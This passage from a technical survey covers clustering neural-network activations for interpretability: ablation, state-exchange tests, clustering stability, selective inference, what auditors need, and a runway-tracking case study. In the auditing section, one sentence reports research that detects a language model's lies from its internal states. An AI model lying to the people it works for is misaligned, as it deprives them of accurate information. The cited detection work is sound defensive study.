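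The researchers used the known errors to compare methods that explain a single prediction by crediting individual parts of the input. Their own method, AGRA, combines several training runs to reduce noise, and it located the time steps with errors best. This is a stronger test than asking people whether an explanation looks sensible. However, the known answer again describes the data, and a network might estimate quality from other signs. Combining several training runs may also hide peculiarities of the one network that an analyst wants to explain.

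Millan and Achard didn't group the signals, but their design would suit a grouping method. Suppose half the signals have an early spike and half have a late drift, with sizes chosen so that both kinds receive the same range of scores. Clustering the activations might then separate the two kinds where clustering the scores couldn't. It probably wouldn't work in a fully collapsed last layer, where the activations vary only with the output. Even a successful separation wouldn't show that the network uses the difference, because the activations might only preserve it from the input.

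### Removing part of the network

Clustering finds correlated activity, and Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that their paths don't establish causes. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, gives three possible reasons why parts of a network are active together: they may jointly perform a function, they may respond to the same earlier signal but have little effect on the output, or they may add similar signals that the rest of the network cancels.

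To distinguish these cases, Xu clustered attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words, and then ablated a cluster by setting its outputs to zero. For comparison, Xu also ablated random sets of the same number of heads. In four tests on two models of conventional design, removing the cluster did more damage than removing the random sets. In one test, removing a cluster of five heads raised the prediction loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for five random sets. This result is less convincing because the model had answered only 1% of the examples correctly before any heads were removed.

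The method failed on a model that sends each input through only some of its components. The clusters matched known types of head much better than chance, but removing the chosen cluster improved the model's predictions. Judged by the statistical check alone, the cluster would have wrongly seemed to be a working unit.

Ablation can have specific effects when it works. *ADAG* (2026) reports the effects of removing clusters of hidden units from a language model that answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Most removals had little effect, but removing a cluster associated with capital cities changed the answer to "Texas", and removing one associated with Dallas and Texas cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7%.

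Setting values to zero can also create misleading effects. Suppose a unit in the last layer of the bike network always has a value between 4.9 and 5.1, and its output weight is 20. Ablation lowers every forecast by about 100 bikes, although the unit never accounts for more than 4 bikes of the difference between two hours' forecasts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing each value with one from another real input. A unit can also seem unimportant because others carry the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) gives this as the reason removing single units barely changed a language model's predictions.

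A related problem is that strongly active units may not strongly affect the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) compares groups based on activations with groups based on contributions to the output. In the deeper half of an image network, removing the activation groups linked to a class hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. Removing the contribution groups was much more effective.

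In the last layer of a regression network, a unit's contribution is its activation multiplied by its output weight. In the two-unit network, the input (2, 1) produces activations of 2 and 1, and contributions of 4 and −1. Clustering contributions also removes the scaling problem, because rescaling a unit's weights without changing the network's output leaves the unit's contribution the same.

### Exchanging states between two inputs

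If a network treats two inputs alike, exchanging some part of its internal state between them should make no difference. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces some of the base's internal values with the source's, and lets the network finish the calculation. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) sets this out in a formula. Let h(x) be a layer's activations and g the rest of the network, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Exchanging the whole layer then gives:

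output after the exchange = g(h(source))

If all information passes through that layer, this equals f(source). The two-unit network gives 4 for the input (2, 1) and 49 for (20, 10), so giving (2, 1) the activation values of (20, 10) changes its output from 4 to 49. But both units are on for both inputs, so the inputs belong to the same activation region, and exchanging their on/off patterns changes nothing.

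The opposite happens with (2, 1) and (1, 1.5). Both have an output of 4, so exchanging their activation values changes neither output. But the second unit is on for (2, 1) and off for (1, 1.5). Imposing the pattern (on, off) on (2, 1) removes the second unit's contribution of −1 and raises the output to 5. Imposing (on, on) on (1, 1.5) makes the second unit pass on its sum of −0.5 instead of zero, which raises the output to 4.5.

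| Pair of inputs | Original outputs | After exchanging activation values | After exchanging on/off patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (20, 10) | 4 and 49 | 49 and 4 | 4 and 49 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 1.5) | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4.5 |

Swapping a whole layer's activation values between two inputs tests whether they have the same output, while swapping their complete on/off patterns tests whether the same linear formula gives the right output for both. An analyst who says that two inputs are "treated alike" has to specify which test they mean, because each pair in the table passes one and fails the other. In a deeper network, the experimenter must impose the pattern on every layer, because a change in one layer can switch units in later layers on or off.

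Exchanging patterns can have little effect on the output even when the slopes differ. At (1.1, 1) both units are on, and switching the second one off changes the output only from 3.1 to 3.2, although it doubles the slope for x₁ from 1 to 2. If the exact formulas are available, comparing their slopes is more informative.

#### Exchanging only some of the units

Exchanging only some units can reveal how a network reaches its output, but only if there is a prediction to compare the result with. Replacing the first unit's value for (2, 1) with its value for (20, 10), which is 29, produces an output of 58, which neither input produced originally. *PLOT* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to make the same exchange in the proposed explanation and in the network and compare the results. Suppose the explanation is "double the amount by which x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, subtract the amount by which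 x₁ exceeds x₂, and add 1". Replacing the first amount with 29 gives 58 − 1 + 1 = 58, which matches the network.

*Parasite Features* (2026) defines a strict form of this test that requires a match for every pair of base and source inputs. A surrogate for a regression network will rarely match it exactly, so the experimenter should choose an acceptable error, such as 10 bikes, before running the test.

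Exchanging the group means applying the source group's formula to the base input. The formula for the group of (1, 1.5) is 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, which gives 5 at (2, 1), the same output as imposing the pattern. Groups made by clustering activation vectors have no such exact counterpart inside the network.

Partial exchanges can also create states that no real input produces. If the input is (2, 1) and only the second unit's value is taken from (20, 10), the activations become 2 and 10. The only input with those activations is (6.5, −3.5), which is impossible if x₂ is, say, a rainfall measurement. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such states among the main risks of exchange tests, along with moving correlated variables together and overlooking a second mechanism for the same behaviour.

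### Interventions on clusters of activations

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 appear to have intervened on clusters of activations, and the available examples mostly concern language or image models. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing groups of inputs. They fitted a form of Gaussian mixture to language-model activations and described each activation by its cluster's centre and its position relative to that centre. They then tested whether changing these parts changed the model's answers as intended.

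For an entity's continent, language or country, the cluster centres alone worked about as well as the full description. But for a variable that points to the position of an answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% when the test used only the centres. Position within a cluster therefore mattered for that variable, and it is likely to matter in regression too, especially if the activations form a band along which the forecast changes.

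Other results are mixed. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports only one cluster for which predicting from the activations and deliberately changing them supported the same interpretation. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) reports an experiment that swapped image patches instead of internal values. Inserting a patch from the same cluster raised a unit's activation by 0.15 on average, while inserting one from the unit's other cluster lowered it. The experiment measured the unit's response, not the network's final output.

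*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) provides a more precise tool. For each unit, it takes the image regions that activate the unit most and clusters them by which units in the previous layer contributed to the activation. It then divides the unit into one subunit per cluster. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the network's output stays the same until an experimenter changes a subunit. The method was tested on image models, but the same division would work for a unit in a ReLU regression network.

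None of these studies tested groups of inputs in a regression network. The simplest such test would replace each activation vector with its group's centre. An experimenter has to do this before the last hidden layer. The output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations plus a constant, so using the centre there always gives the group's average forecast and reveals nothing new.

The choice of pairs also matters, because two inputs in the same group are usually closer together than two in different groups. Exchanging some of their values will therefore usually change the output less, even if the groups are arbitrary bins. A fair test would compare pairs within a group to equally distant pairs across a boundary. For the radio receiver, one pair might have signal-to-noise ratios of 3.9 and 4.1 decibels, on either side of a boundary at 4, and another might have 5.9 and 6.1, within one group.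 If exchanges across the boundary have no larger effect than exchanges within a group, the boundary is probably arbitrary.

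## Whether a second analyst gets the same groups and can check them

Ablations and exchanges test groups that an analyst has already found. A second analyst who starts from the same network may find different groups, and both sets may pass the tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a similar case that didn't involve clustering, in which two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performs an algorithmic task, though each explanation seemed valid.

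### Choices that change the groups

Clustering gives analysts many opportunities to diverge. For the bike network, they would have to make at least these choices:

| Choice | Some alternatives |
|---|---|
| Layer | First hidden layer, second, or both |
| What to record | Activation values or on/off states |
| Scaling | Raw values, or each unit divided by its largest value |
| Distance | Euclidean distance, or one that gives active units extra weight |
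| Algorithm | K-means, Gaussian mixture, hierarchical clustering, HDBSCAN |
| Number of groups | Five, 50, or whatever a minimum group size produces |
| Random seed | Different starting centres |
| Sample | Both years of rentals, or only 2011 |
| Network | The original, or one retrained from a different seed |

With only two options for each of these nine choices, there would be 512 different procedures. Some choices greatly affect the result. In the radio receiver study, slightly increasing the minimum group size reduced the number of groups from 998 to two.

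Retraining differs from the other choices because it produces another network. The new network's hidden units have different weights and don't correspond to the old ones in any fixed way, but the two sets of groups can still be compared because both divide up the same hours. If the groups change after retraining, they may still explain the one network in use well, but they are a poor basis for claims about bike rentals or about how such networks usually handle them.

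#### Why no algorithm settles the matter

A better algorithm can't remove all of this freedom. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered algorithms that receive only the distances between points and return a grouping. He proved that none of them can have all three of these properties:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
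- **Richness:** for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within groups and stretching distances between groups leaves the groups unchanged.

To see why, suppose an algorithm has all three properties and is given four points. By richness, some distances make it return a single group of four, and others make it return two pairs. By consistency, it must then return the single group whenever all distances are below some value a. It must also return the two pairs whenever the distances within pairs are small enough and those between pairs are at least some value b. If the pairs are slightly less than a apart and the distances within each pair are tiny, the algorithm returns one group. If all the distances are then multiplied by the same number so that the pairs are b apart, and the distances within pairs are still small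 enough, it must return the two pairs. This contradicts scale invariance, which requires the groups to stay the same.

Kleinberg shows that any two of the properties are compatible, using single linkage, which satisfies a different pair depending on when it stops merging. K-means lacks richness because it always returns k groups, and it also violates consistency. A rule that merges all points closer than a fixed distance lacks scale invariance. This is awkward for ReLU networks, because rescaling a layer's weights can change the distances between its activation vectors without changing any forecast.

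Clustering can still be useful despite the theorem, because the consistency requirement is debatable. If the hours in one group contract into two tight clumps, the distances within the group have only shrunk, yet most people would now see two groups. But the theorem does rule out defending a grouping by claiming that any reasonable algorithm would have found it.

### Measuring agreement

One analyst's group 3 may be another's group 1, so the usual measures of agreement ignore the labels and count pairs of inputs. Warrens and van der Hoef (2019), in *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs*, use four counts. N is the number of pairs in total, P the number that the first analyst puts in the same group, Q the number that the second analyst does, and T the number that both do. The adjusted Rand index is then:

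AR = 2(NT − PQ) / (N(P + Q) − 2PQ)

It equals 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose two analysts each sort ten hours into two groups of five, with this overlap:

| | Second analyst, group A | Second analyst, group B |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst, group 1 | 4 | 1 |
| First analyst, group 2 | 1 | 4 |

Ten hours form 45 pairs. Each analyst has 20 pairs whose hours fall in the same group, and 12 of these pairs are common to both analysts. The index is 2(45 × 12 − 20 × 20) / (45 × 40 − 2 × 20 × 20) = 280/1,000 = 0.28. Twelve shared pairs is a modest result, even though the analysts agree on eight hours out of ten, because groups of these sizes would share about nine pairs by chance.

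The index can also overstate agreement. Warrens and van der Hoef show that it mainly reflects the large groups, because the number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size. Suppose two analysts group 100 hours, and both put the same 90 in one group. Each splits the other ten into two groups of five, but each of the first analyst's groups shares three hours with one of the second's and two with the other. The index is 0.98 for all 100 hours but −0.08, slightly worse than chance, for those ten. If the ten are the stormy hours that the analysts wanted to understand, 0.98 greatly overstates their agreement on those hours.

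*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index for large groups of equal size. When some groups are small, it recommends adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing one grouping helps predict the other. A simpler precaution is to report, for each group, the share of its pairs of inputs that the other analyst also keeps together. In the example, that share is 100% for the large group and 40% for each small one. Analysts who use HDBSCAN should also state how they count ungrouped inputs. If both leave out the same 90 hours and count them as a group, they will get the same score of 0.98.

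An analyst can check this alone by comparing several runs of the same method. Cheng and colleagues take the small spread of REALM's test errors over five runs as a sign of stability, in contrast to MLM's large variation. However, runs with the same errors could still group the hours differently. Comparing the groups themselves would give more direct evidence.

### What stability can establish

The standard way to measure stability is to make many altered versions of the data, by taking random subsamples or adding noise, then cluster each version and average the disagreement over all pairs of results. *Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) reviews these procedures and the theory behind them. Altering the data too much destroys the structure the analyst is looking for, but any result looks stable if the changes are too small.

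Instability also tends to rise with the number of groups requested, even when the data has no real groups. Analysts therefore often divide it by the instability of artificial data without groups, which they can make by shuffling each unit's values separately across the inputs. For a regression network, this comparison can mislead because shuffling also destroys the relations between units, turning a narrow band of activations into a shapeless cloud. K-means will probably divide the band more consistently than the cloud, so the band will seem to contain groups even if it has none.

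The most important theoretical result concerns an idealised version of k-means that always finds the best solution. If there is a single best solution, the groups become perfectly stable as the sample grows, even if k is the wrong number of groups. They stay unstable only if several solutions tie for best, usually because the data is symmetric. In von Luxburg's example, there are three clusters, two of them close together. With k = 2, the idealised algorithm always merges the close pair, so the result is stable but has too few groups. She calls the interpretation of this theorem "distressing", though she adds that it partly reflects the idealisation.

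Ordinary k-means can stop at different solutions, which makes instability more informative. For two well-separated bell-shaped clusters and k = 3, with suitable starting centres, the algorithm splits one cluster in about half the runs and the other in the rest. With k = 2 it is stable. So if the data has clear groups, instability suggests k is too large. Stability is harder to interpret, because k may be right or too small.

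The five equal bins of bike forecasts would also be stable. A second analyst with another large sample would get almost the same bins, because the algorithm and the range of the data would determine them. *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) proposes a stricter criterion, that the groups should be stable and no group should contain a stable division. The five bins should fail it, because k-means would reliably cut each of them in half.

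The theory is of little use for large numbers of groups. According to von Luxburg, the results apply when there are around 10 true groups, not around 100, and when the groups are compact enough for their centres to represent them. She calls the question of whether a dataset contains 100 or 105 groups "pretty useless". REALM has 150 housing groups, far more than the results cover.

### When a noisy input keeps its group

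An analyst may also want to know whether a single input would stay in its group if its measurements were slightly wrong. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound for a simplified version of REALM. Each group k has a list of weights vₖ, and an input x goes to the group with the highest score vₖ·x. The margin m(x) is the difference between the highest score and the next highest. Noise with standard deviation σ then disturbs each input number independently. If no list of weights is longer than B and there are K groups, the probability that the input changes groups is at most:

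exp( −½ [ m(x)/(2σB) − √(2 ln(K − 1)) ]² )

This holds when the expression in square brackets is positive. Otherwise the bound is 1, which is true of any probability and therefore useless. To get any guarantee, the input needs a margin of:

m(x) > 2σB√(2 ln(K − 1))

With σ = 0.1 and B = 1, five groups require a margin of 0.2 × √(2 ln 4), or about 0.33. The table also gives the margin at which the bound falls to 5%.

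| Groups | Margin for any guarantee | Margin for at most a 5% chance of changing groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 1.05 |
| 150 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Thirty times as many groups therefore need less than twice the margin. This comparison assumes that an input's margin stays the same as groups are added. In practice, adding groups often puts a competing group close to an input, which reduces its margin. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves this effect out.

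An input that fails the condition may still stay in its group. The condition only determines when this bound becomes informative, and the bound is fairly loose. Adding up the probabilities that each rival group overtakes the current one gives a tighter limit on the chance of a change, which is 19% at a margin of 0.33 with five groups and 12% at a margin of 0.63 with 150 groups.

A simpler result in the same analysis, which needs no probabilities, is that an input keeps its group under any disturbance shorter than its margin divided by the largest difference between the winning group's weights and a rival's. With B = 1 that difference can be as large as 2, so a margin of 0.33 guarantees that the group stays the same only for disturbances shorter than about 0.17. Noise of 0.1 in each of the 19 bike inputs has a typical length of 0.44, which is above that limit.

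#### What the bound assumes

The analysis assumes that the true groups are known, that the relationship within each group is exactly linear, and that only a few inputs matter in each group. But REALM has to find its groups from the student network's on/off patterns, and its formulas use nearly all the inputs. Cheng and colleagues add a term to the bound for errors in learning the groups, but they don't derive its size.

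The noise is also unrealistic for some inputs. Thermometers have small random errors, but adding independent noise to the sine and cosine of the hour produces times that don't exist. A day either is or isn't a working day, so changing that input by 10% is meaningless. For such inputs, an analyst would learn more from testing real alternatives, such as the next hour or the same hour on a holiday.

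The bound assumes that the groups stay fixed when an input changes. It doesn't cover a second analyst training a new student and clustering its patterns, which may produce different groups.

#### Results for different numbers of groups

Cheng and colleagues expected a trade-off because more groups can follow a curved surface more closely but leave fewer inputs for estimating each group's formula. They track this by dividing the number of training inputs, n, by Kp ln p, where p is the number of input features. A low value means there is little data for each formula.

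The tests of REALM used 5, 10, 50, 100, 150 and 200 groups. On the bike data, the error was lowest at 10 groups and rose after that. This fits the expected trade-off, though it may be partly chance. On the housing data, the error kept falling up to 200 groups, but the gain beyond 150 was small, so 150 was chosen to make the model easier to interpret. For classifiers, more groups improved predictions of forest type but made predictions steadily worse for small colour photographs.

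The ratio doesn't identify the best number of groups. It is about 4.0 for both the bike data with 50 groups and the housing data with 200, but at that value the bike error was already past its lowest point, while the housing error was still falling. These curves also measure only prediction error and would look the same if the groups changed completely from run to run, so they support the claim about accuracy better than the claim about stability.

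### Testing groups on the data that formed them

After finding two groups, many analysts run a standard test to see whether the groups differ. This test almost always succeeds. Draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and split them at the median. No groups are present, but the halves have means near −0.8 and 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in each. The t statistic, which divides the difference between the means by its standard error, is then:

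t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

Analysts usually treat a value above 2 as evidence of a real difference, but here the difference exists only because the split separated the small numbers from the large ones.

Statisticians call this double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and reports that it remains common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology. In genomics, for example, researchers cluster cells by gene activity and then test whether the clusters differ in gene activity.

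#### What held-out data can fix

Using fresh data doesn't fix this test. If we sort 100 new numbers with the old cut, which is near 0, the t statistic is again about 13, because the numbers being compared also determine which side they fall on. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated datasets that contained no groups. They clustered one part of each dataset, assigned the rest to the clusters, and tested only the newly assigned points. The ordinary test still produced false positives far too often.

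Held-out data is useful for testing claims that aren't automatically true because of how inputs are assigned to groups. For example, an analyst can check whether a rule about the weather and the hour predicts a new input's group, or whether each group's formula reproduces the network's forecasts for new hours. Either test could fail, but a test of whether new hours in different groups have different activations would almost always pass, because the activations determine the groups.

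#### Selective inference

Gao and colleagues offer a test that accounts for the clustering. An ordinary p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true means are equal. Theirs is calculated only over datasets in which the algorithm would return the same two clusters. To find these datasets, the method moves the two clusters together or apart along the line between their centres and records the distances at which the algorithm still finds them. In one example, the centres were 4 units apart, and the algorithm recovered the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore measures how unusual a distance of 4 is among distances of at least 2.8.

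The calculation is exact for several common kinds of hierarchical clustering. Later work extended the approach to k-means, and *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) gives valid p-values for any linkage by adding randomness to the merging of clusters.

The original test assumes independent observations with normally distributed noise that is equally large in every direction. Activations don't fit these assumptions well, because consecutive hours have similar weather and a ReLU unit can output exactly zero for most inputs. The resulting p-values are therefore approximate.

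Selective inference guards against groups made from pure noise, but a small p-value can't distinguish natural groups from useful bins. The test checks whether the true means of two clusters differ, and they do even when the clusters are slices of a continuous band. The receiver's noisiest fifth of signals has different activations from its clearest fifth, so the test should reject equality even though no gap separates them.

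### What an auditor needs

An outside auditor has to rely on whatever the developer provides. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access includes the weights and activations and allows the auditor to change them. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. For group explanations, different checks need different materials:

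| Question for the auditor | Materials needed |
|---|---|
| Do the groups' formulas reproduce the network's forecasts? | The formulas, the rule for assigning inputs, and permission to query the network |
| Does repeating the procedure give the same groups? | Recorded activations, the matching inputs, code, settings and random seeds |
| Do the groups survive a different layer or new inputs? | Weights, or permission to run the network and record its activations |
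| Does changing the network's internal state have the predicted effect? | Weights, or permission to run such experiments |
| How many inputs does the explanation leave out? | A list of ungrouped inputs |
| Did the analyst choose the neatest of many results? | A log of every run, including the rejected ones |
| Do the groups reappear after retraining? | Training data, training code and settings |

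Developers probably omit the log of rejected runs more often than anything else, yet the log can change how a result should be interpreted. If an analyst runs 20 independent tests on data with no groups and accepts any result below the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will wrongly find groups. Without the log, an auditor would see only the accepted result and wouldn't know about the other tests.

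#### What outputs alone can't check

An auditor can measure a surrogate's fidelity using only the network's outputs. The auditor can also estimate the network's slopes by changing one input slightly and seeing how much the forecast changes.

But an analyst can't confirm from outputs alone that the groups match anything inside the network. A teacher network and a student network that both compute the absolute value of x can have different groups, and the analyst can't tell them apart with any number of queries. Casper and colleagues add that explanation methods limited to inputs and outputs often fail to identify which features caused a decision. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading.

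*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how much internal access helps. In one task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with a small classifier's response to a different input, and a second network, the detector, had to spot the false answers. When the detector saw only the predicted class, it did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. Its AUC rose by an average of 0.08 when it also saw the classifier's raw score, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer and by 0.05 with the first, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

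The results were different when the auditor had to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditing network reduced the error by up to 0.10, while internal access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect for a quantity that depends only on outputs. A regression network outputs a number, which is more like a classifier's raw score than its predicted class, so its auditor may have a slight advantage over one who sees only predicted classes. Even so, an auditor should mostly need more queries to check claims about forecasts, and access to the activations to check claims about them.

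More access doesn't guarantee that a result will generalise. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues trained detectors to recognise one kind of lie from a language model's internal states. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 for that kind of lie but 0.67 for other kinds. An auditor who learns to recognise groups from activations could overfit in the same way.

#### Getting access

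*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access, which lets an auditor see a model's outputs but not its internals, should be the minimum for any audit because it shows how the actual system behaves and works for any type of model. That minimum still allows auditors to ask for more access when a claim concerns the network's internals.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to the internals and training data of the most advanced AI systems remains "highly limited" and depends on what developers allow. A small regression network should be easier to share, but its weights may still be a trade secret. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights. Auditors could also work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

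If a developer supplies recorded activations but not the full network, an auditor who also has the bike network's 64 output weights and its constant can check that each recorded last-layer vector gives the forecast the network produced. Checking the earlier layers requires the network's other weights.

### Criteria for a good explanation

Groups that every analyst can reproduce may still explain little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a valid explanation of a network's mechanism must concern the network and not just the data, refer to things that exist inside the network, make testable predictions, and trace the causal steps from input to output.

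Testability is the only requirement that clustering clearly meets. Whether it meets the others depends on the method. The exact formula for an activation region comes closest to meeting all four, because it follows from the network's own weights and units. REALM's groups exist in the student but may not exist in the teacher, and the boundaries between k-means groups may be artifacts of the algorithm.

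Among valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer those that are simple, work on data collected later, and are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. They rate clustering as middling on being hard to vary, and as poor on unification (connecting separate observations) and on its use of general laws.

The criterion is useful for judging bins, but it doesn't determine how many to use. Once the number is fixed at five, moving a boundary between the forecast bins makes the fit worse, so the boundaries are hard to vary. Six bins fit slightly better, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much complexity a bin adds, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on how to measure simplicity.

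#### Whether the groups help people

User studies of group explanations are scarce. Bäuerle and colleagues asked practitioners to name image groups but didn't measure whether the groups helped anyone predict the network's behaviour or notice its mistakes.

A study with a regression network could measure both. Some participants would see groups made from activations, and others would see the same number of equal forecast bins. Everyone would then estimate the network's forecasts for new hours and pick out the hours where it is probably wrong. If the activation groups didn't lead to better answers, the extra work of making them would be hard to justify for these tasks.

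#### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work, build in automatic logging, and make the systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. High-risk systems include most that score people's creditworthiness, but probably not one that forecasts bike rentals. The Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. It doesn't prescribe a method of explanation, set a minimum fidelity for a surrogate, or require that groups be stable or that a second analyst reproduce them.

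Most of the high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery.

Voluntary guidance can be more specific about explanations than the AI Act. Casper and colleagues quote a report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology says an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the system's process. A surrogate that matches all of the network's forecasts but groups the inputs differently could meet the Act's general wording but not this standard.

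## A case study of a network that tracks an aircraft's position on the runway

Researchers tested most of the methods described so far on benchmark datasets, and many of them only on classifiers. *Case Study* (Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) applies activation rules to a regression network from Boeing, which was developing a system to guide taxiing aircraft. The network takes one colour image from a camera on the aircraft and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller uses both to steer.

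The network has five convolutional layers, followed by three dense hidden layers with 100, 50 and 10 units. Each unit in a dense layer receives every value from the layer before.

### Turning a distance into a yes-or-no property

The team used Prophecy, a tool that looks for rules of the form "if these units are on and those are off, the output has this property". The property must be either true or false for each input, so the team couldn't use a distance in metres directly. Instead, they used Boeing's definition of a correct output, which requires the estimated distance to be within 1 metre of the true distance and the estimated angle to be within 5 degrees of the true angle. They looked for rules for each limit separately and for both together.

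Grouping inputs by whether the network's estimate is accurate limits what the rules can explain. If an aircraft is 3 metres from the line, an estimate of 3.9 metres counts as correct and an estimate of 4.1 does not. An aircraft far to the left of the line can be in the same group as one directly on it, provided both estimates are accurate. The rules therefore describe which inputs the network estimates accurately, but not why it estimated 3 metres instead of 5.

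### How Prophecy finds its rules

The method has five steps:

1. Run the images through the network and record which units in a chosen layer are on.
2. Label each image "yes" or "no", depending on whether the output has the property.
3. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the on/off states. At each branch, the tree asks about the unit that best separates the two labels.
4. Follow each path through the tree to its end. If all the images there have the same label, the conditions along the path become a rule, and the number of images is its support.
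5. Check the rule on held-out images.

Here is a made-up example with six images and three units:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Error (metres) | Within 1 metre? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Off | Off | On | 0.2 | Yes |
| B | Off | Off | Off | 0.7 | Yes |
| C | Off | Off | On | 0.4 | Yes |
| D | Off | On | On | 1.8 | No |
| E | On | On | Off | 2.5 | No |
| F | On | Off | Off | 1.3 | No |

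A tree that splits on unit 1 first separates out the two images with that unit on, both of which have incorrect outputs. It then splits on unit 2 to separate D from A, B and C. The rule for correct outputs is "units 1 and 2 are off", with a support of three. Unit 3 doesn't appear in any rule, so the group contains images with different complete on/off patterns.

Starting with unit 2 would have worked equally well. The rule for correct outputs would be the same, but the incorrect images would form the groups {D, E} and {F} instead of {E, F} and {D}. Ties like this are one reason a second analyst may get different rules from the same network.

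*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes the current version of the tool, which can now use thresholds on activation values as well as on/off states, and has a setting that fixes the random seed. The paper's regression example is a network that predicts the noise of an airfoil, a wing-shaped section, from five measurements such as frequency and air speed. A prediction counts as correct if its error is below 0.192, the network's average error on the training data. The user has to label the predictions as correct or incorrect before running the tool.

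### The rules for the runway network

Kadron and colleagues used 13,885 images with known positions. They extracted rules from each of the three dense layers and from all three together, and kept those with a support of at least 10. This gave 396 rules for correct behaviour and 418 for incorrect behaviour. These totals cover three properties and four choices of layer, so each combination has on average about 33 rules for correct behaviour and 35 for incorrect behaviour.

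One rule for correct distance estimates requires units 53, 33, 71, 64 and 67 of the first dense layer to be off. Its support is 1,792 images, or 13% of the total. The layer's other 95 units can be on or off, which leaves about 4 × 10²⁸ conceivable patterns for that layer alone. A short rule can therefore cover many images that grouping by complete patterns would separate.

One rule for incorrect distance estimates requires units 53 and 20 to be on and units 29, 49, 15, 95 and 25 to be off. Unit 53 is off in the first rule and on in the second, so it helps distinguish accurate estimates from inaccurate ones. This doesn't show that the unit causes the errors, because the team didn't test the effect of changing its value.

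The images in a group don't share an exact linear formula either, even if their complete patterns match. The network uses exponential linear units (ELUs), which return their input z if it is positive and eᶻ − 1 otherwise. Kadron and colleagues count a unit as off if its value is zero or less. But an off unit still outputs a value between −1 and 0 that varies nonlinearly with z, so the affine result for ReLU networks doesn't apply.

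#### Results on the test images

Kadron and colleagues evaluated the rules on 2,777 test images. A rule's precision is the share of the images satisfying it that have the property it predicts. They report very good precision for the rules for correct behaviour and more than 70% for the rules for incorrect behaviour.

These results probably make the rules look better than they are. The team reported the rules that had the best F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on the test images, and with hundreds of rules to choose from, some will score well partly by luck.

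The test images may also be very similar to the ones used to find the rules. There are 2,777 test images, and *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) later analysed the network with 11,108 images from Boeing. These are exactly one fifth and four fifths of 13,885, so the test set was probably part of the same collection. If the team selected it at random, many test images would be almost identical to images recorded just before or after them. Holding out whole taxiing runs would be a stricter test.

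Precision should also be compared with a baseline. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues, 2023) reports an average distance error of 0.366 metres on a test set. At most 37% of the images can therefore have errors above 1 metre, so calling every estimate correct would give a precision of at least 63%. The baseline could be quite different for other images, such as those used by Păsăreanu and colleagues, who report an average error of 1.185 metres.

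### What the image maps showed

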